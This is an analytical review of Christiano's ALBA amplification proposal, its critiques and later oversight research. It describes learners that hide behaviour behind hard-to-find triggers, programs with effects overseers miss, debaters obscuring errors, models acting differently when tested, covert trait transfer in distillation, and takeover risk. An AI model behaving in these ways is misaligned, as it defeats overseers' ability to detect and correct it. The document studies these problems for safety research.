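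He called a barrier of this kind an obstruction. It divides possible systems into a weaker set and a stronger set, and amplifying a weak system never produces anything as good as a strong one. In his simplest example, a person's brain contains a random function that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every string of binary digits. The only way to learn a value is to read the person the string, one digit per second. If amplification lasts N seconds, no arrangement of copies of the person can find the value for a string of N + 1 digits, because no copy has time to hear the whole string.

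It would not matter if a system lacked some random digits. Christiano thought that missing facts about human values might be tolerable too, since the system could stay under human control and learn them later. The worst case is a system that lacks information about how to predict or act effectively, because a rival that has this information could outcompete it.

Wei Dai suggested that amplification may lose some of what people gain from ordinary learning. Understanding an explanation changes how a person thinks in ways they can't fully put into words. In meta-execution, Christiano's preferred amplification procedure in 2017, many short-lived copies of an agent each handle a small part of a task. Someone who studies for a month keeps what they can't write down, but a copy loses it when it stops.

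### Whether good parts make a good whole

Yudkowsky (2018), a co-founder of MIRI, argued in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* that the textbook problem is also a problem for alignment. He imagined workers who start the day knowing arithmetic and can get as far as algebra by the end of it. Together they have to invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus. If they succeed by following steps that none of them understands, their good intentions have no influence on the result, because none of them can tell whether the group is using the method for good or for harm.

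Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole, and said that his argument didn't assume they do. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures. He wanted to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. This answers the general objection but doesn't show that any particular way of combining agents is safe, which is most of what the Bootstrapping Lemma asserts.

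Stuart Armstrong, who wrote the critical post about ALBA, doubted that "aligned" has a meaning independent of capacity. In his example, a scoring rule matches human happiness in every situation people can think of. Each learner could pass the rule on unchanged until one was strong enough to push the world into situations nobody had considered, where following the rule would be disastrous. Christiano replied that a person can try their best to help even an alien whose mind works nothing like theirs, and that a learner with this motive would not choose a rule that people could see was against their interests. He conceded that a learner may generalize catastrophically to unseen situations. Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano considered it a separate problem of making machine learning reliable, but ALBA still needs a solution to it.

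### What an overseer can miss

Yudkowsky gives the example of a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. People can easily score it by running it and counting the moves. But the program also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals, which no test of its cube-solving would reveal. If an overseer in ALBA missed something like this, it would reward the learner anyway, and copies of that learner would then make up the next overseer.

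Christiano relied on a smarter overseer to catch such flaws through informed oversight, and on methods such as red teaming to find rare failures. He thought both were hard problems. He wrote that if someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

Even a smarter overseer might miss hidden flaws in the learner it trains. In 2018 a commenter on the research agenda pointed out that the induction doesn't rule this out. It can establish that an amplified system performs well on average and does nothing to undermine human control, but neither implies that the system can detect every hidden flaw in another system. The induction therefore also needs a guarantee that each overseer can find such flaws in its learner.

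Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that a red team could miss a learner that misbehaves only when its input passes a test that is easy to run but hard to satisfy. For example, the learner might wait for a message containing the prime factors of some enormous number. It can check the factors by multiplying them, but a red team that can't find them will never trigger the behaviour. Christiano hoped the team could instead show how a failure was conceivable, or that researchers could inspect what the learner's decisions depended on. He called these ideas plausible, so they were open to Taylor's original complaint.

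Small failure rates may also grow with repeated amplification. Suppose each call to the first learner has a one-in-a-million chance of failing badly, an amplified answer takes 100 calls, and a single failure ruins it. The chance of a ruined answer is then at most 100 times one in a million, or 10⁻⁴. If the next learner, distilled from this amplified system, fails at that rate, another 100 calls raise the limit to 10⁻². After a third level the limit is 1, so it no longer rules out any failure rate.

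This is an upper bound, so the true figure may be much lower. If failures were independent, it would be about 63 percent after the third level, and lower still if the person organising the work caught some of the errors. Voting could also help. If three independent attempts each fail with probability 10⁻⁴, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. But copies of one neural network may well fail on the same inputs, and voting would not correct those failures.

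### Evidence in place of proof

Christiano thought that theorists could analyse all three parts of ALBA with a realistic amount of philosophical progress. He expected abstractions such as optimization power (roughly, how strongly a process pushes towards particular outcomes) to be enough, without a model of humans as limited reasoners. He accepted that there would be no formal argument, and aimed for one based on plausible empirical assumptions with very good evidence for them. He expected to change direction many more times, but not to get stuck with arguments "nearly as weak as the current arguments".

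Wei Dai doubted that evidence could establish this much. He saw two ways to justify trusting a process of deliberation. One is to understand what good reasoning is and show that the process follows it, but this seemed impossible if the process contains something opaque, such as a learned imitation of a person. The other is to show that its answers match those a group of people would reach in ideal conditions, but nobody can collect those ideal answers for philosophical questions.

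Christiano wanted to show only that deliberation can make a system smarter without introducing harmful optimization. To explain why he didn't need a complete theory of reasoning, he described buying a toaster built by an engineer less capable than he is in every respect. He has watched the engineer build it and it toasts bread, so he would happily use it without a philosophical understanding of how the engineer designed it. He would also read a relativity textbook by such a person without fearing for his own judgement.

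Wei Dai agreed about the toaster and the textbook, because people have fairly strong evidence that such things don't permanently derail anyone's thinking. He wanted much stronger assurance for a system that would face superintelligent rivals. A textbook could contain subtle mistakes that lead its reader to answer a few questions wrongly, but nobody today can exploit them. He also thought that meta-execution's short-term behaviour might be weak evidence about the long run, because meta-execution discards changes in the copies' minds that could matter later.

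Christiano's toaster example is a good reply to demands for proof of everything. But his confidence in that example came partly from being more capable than the engineer and watching the work. ALBA has to recreate those conditions in every round, with an overseer that can follow what the learner is doing.

### Tests with algorithms and people

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues tested the training loop on five toy problems. In one, a neural network had to work out where an item would end up after a shuffle of 64 items was repeated several times. To find the item's position after eight shuffles, a procedure queried the network for its position after four, then for where four more would move it from there. The procedure could look up the effect of a single shuffle. The network's answers were random at first, but it learned the simplest cases, which let the procedure solve slightly harder ones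 for the network to learn next, and so on.

It learned all five tasks without seeing the correct answers, and almost as quickly as a network that did see them. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that divided up the questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. Errors did accumulate a little on the shuffling task, where the amplified system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the network was on the easier ones they depended on, because each harder question required several correct answers to easier ones.

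This supports the claim that amplification and distillation can increase a system's abilities. But a hand-written algorithm took the human's place, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can divide up interesting real problems. The experiment also measured only whether answers were correct, so it was at most a weak test of alignment.

The nonprofit Ought tried similar ideas with people. Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes an experiment from autumn 2018 in which 103 programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical programming problems. Each person inherited only the notes and code of those before them. They started 40 problems and solved four in 48 hours of work, though one of them working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. In the longest chain, 41 programmers failed to fix a bug in a single line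 of code. The programmers were inexperienced at this way of working and spread thinly over the problems, so the experiment is weak evidence against amplification, but it does show how easily an error can survive when nobody has time to understand the whole problem.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. Experts read film reviews and wrote true and false claims about them, supported by smaller claims and quotations. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. If the judges found any step unlikely to be valid, the whole claim counted as false. Across 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments, this method was right 69 percent of the time for two-level arguments, 65 percent for one-level arguments and 55 percent when judges saw only the claim.

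The researchers chose the scoring settings after seeing the data, and other settings gave accuracies as low as 55 percent for the two-level arguments. The results did not show whether the second level made a real difference. Some mistakes came from cutting up the text. For example, one review called a group of activists "kids" and "brats", which made a claim that they were in high school look true, but other details scattered through the review showed they were older.

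EleutherAI, a research group, also found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, solved nested arithmetic problems more accurately when it worked step by step, but made more errors as the nesting deepened. Its step-by-step accuracy was 66 percent at one level of nesting, 39 percent at two and 17 percent at three, compared with 15, 4 and 2 percent when it answered directly. One wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong.

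### Oversight and distillation since 2025

Later work gives better evidence that weak systems can help train stronger ones. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained several weak language models on problems easy enough for people to label, then combined the models' predictions for each word or part of a word. The combined predictions were better training material for a stronger model, including on unfamiliar kinds of data. This is encouraging for the capability half of ALBA, but it is again a measure of accuracy, not alignment.

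Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied a ladder much like Christiano's, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one that then oversees the next. They measured how well models of different strengths played games that pit an overseer against a deceptive opponent. With a final system 400 points stronger on the Elo scale, the rating scale used in chess, they estimated that the ladder would succeed 52 percent of the time in a debate game but only 10 percent in a game about finding hidden flaws in code. The overseer in their setup is weaker than the system it checks, so the estimates show how much ALBA depends on amplification to make the overseer stronger.

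Debate, a related method in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, has a version of the textbook problem. In 2020, Christiano and Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can break a claim into so many difficult pieces that nobody can find the wrong one, even if everyone knows there may be one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proved that an honest debater can win without far more computing power than its opponent under certain assumptions, including that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the pieces. The proof treats human judgement as a source of answers and does not model how people think, so Christiano was right that some useful theory can do without such a model. Evidence is needed to tell whether real arguments and judges satisfy the assumptions.

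*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports the most worrying result for distillation. The researchers told a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those lists, a second copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. Harmful tendencies passed between models in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations. An overseer reading the lists would have found nothing wrong. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different origins, which suggests building the learner from a different model than its teacher, but a developer who builds each ALBA learner from the last would be exposed to the effect.

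Red teams also face a newer problem. Christiano said in November 2026 that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A system could therefore pass every test a red team devised and still behave differently in use.

### Christiano's later work

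Christiano's 2017 forecast was partly right. He told Yudkowsky in 2018 that he felt he was making "continuous significant progress rather than being stuck". According to AI Impacts, he was still relatively optimistic a year later, but doubted that the eventual algorithm would look like anything he might write down for iterated amplification at that point. He also accepted that the argument that an amplified agent would be aligned was incomplete.

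Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. Its first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, addressed a problem similar to informed oversight. In its example, an AI guards a diamond while people watch through a camera that a thief could fool with a picture. The AI may know that the diamond is gone, but training on human judgements can't distinguish a system that reports what it knows from one that reports what people would believe. The report considered using AI assistants to improve people's understanding, but rejected this as a complete solution because training might produce an AI that understands the world in ways even assisted people would never reach.

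In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu began a new research programme that tried to formalize arguments that fall short of proof, such as estimates that assume two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. This was a serious attempt to fill the gap Taylor had pointed to between a plausible belief and a proof, but it did not supply the missing evidence for ALBA's lemmas.

Christiano later headed AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. In an interview that November, he said that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He hoped that AI systems would work out a solution as they became more capable. That approach depends a good deal on the motives of the earlier systems, as ALBA did.

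In 2019 Christiano told AI Impacts that people would lose 10 percent of the future's expected value by failing to align AI, a figure he admitted was made up. In November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year alone at about 10 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). The two figures measure different things, so they don't show exactly how far his view had moved. He opened his first Hinton Lecture in Toronto that month by calling the risk of a takeover within three years "high" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.
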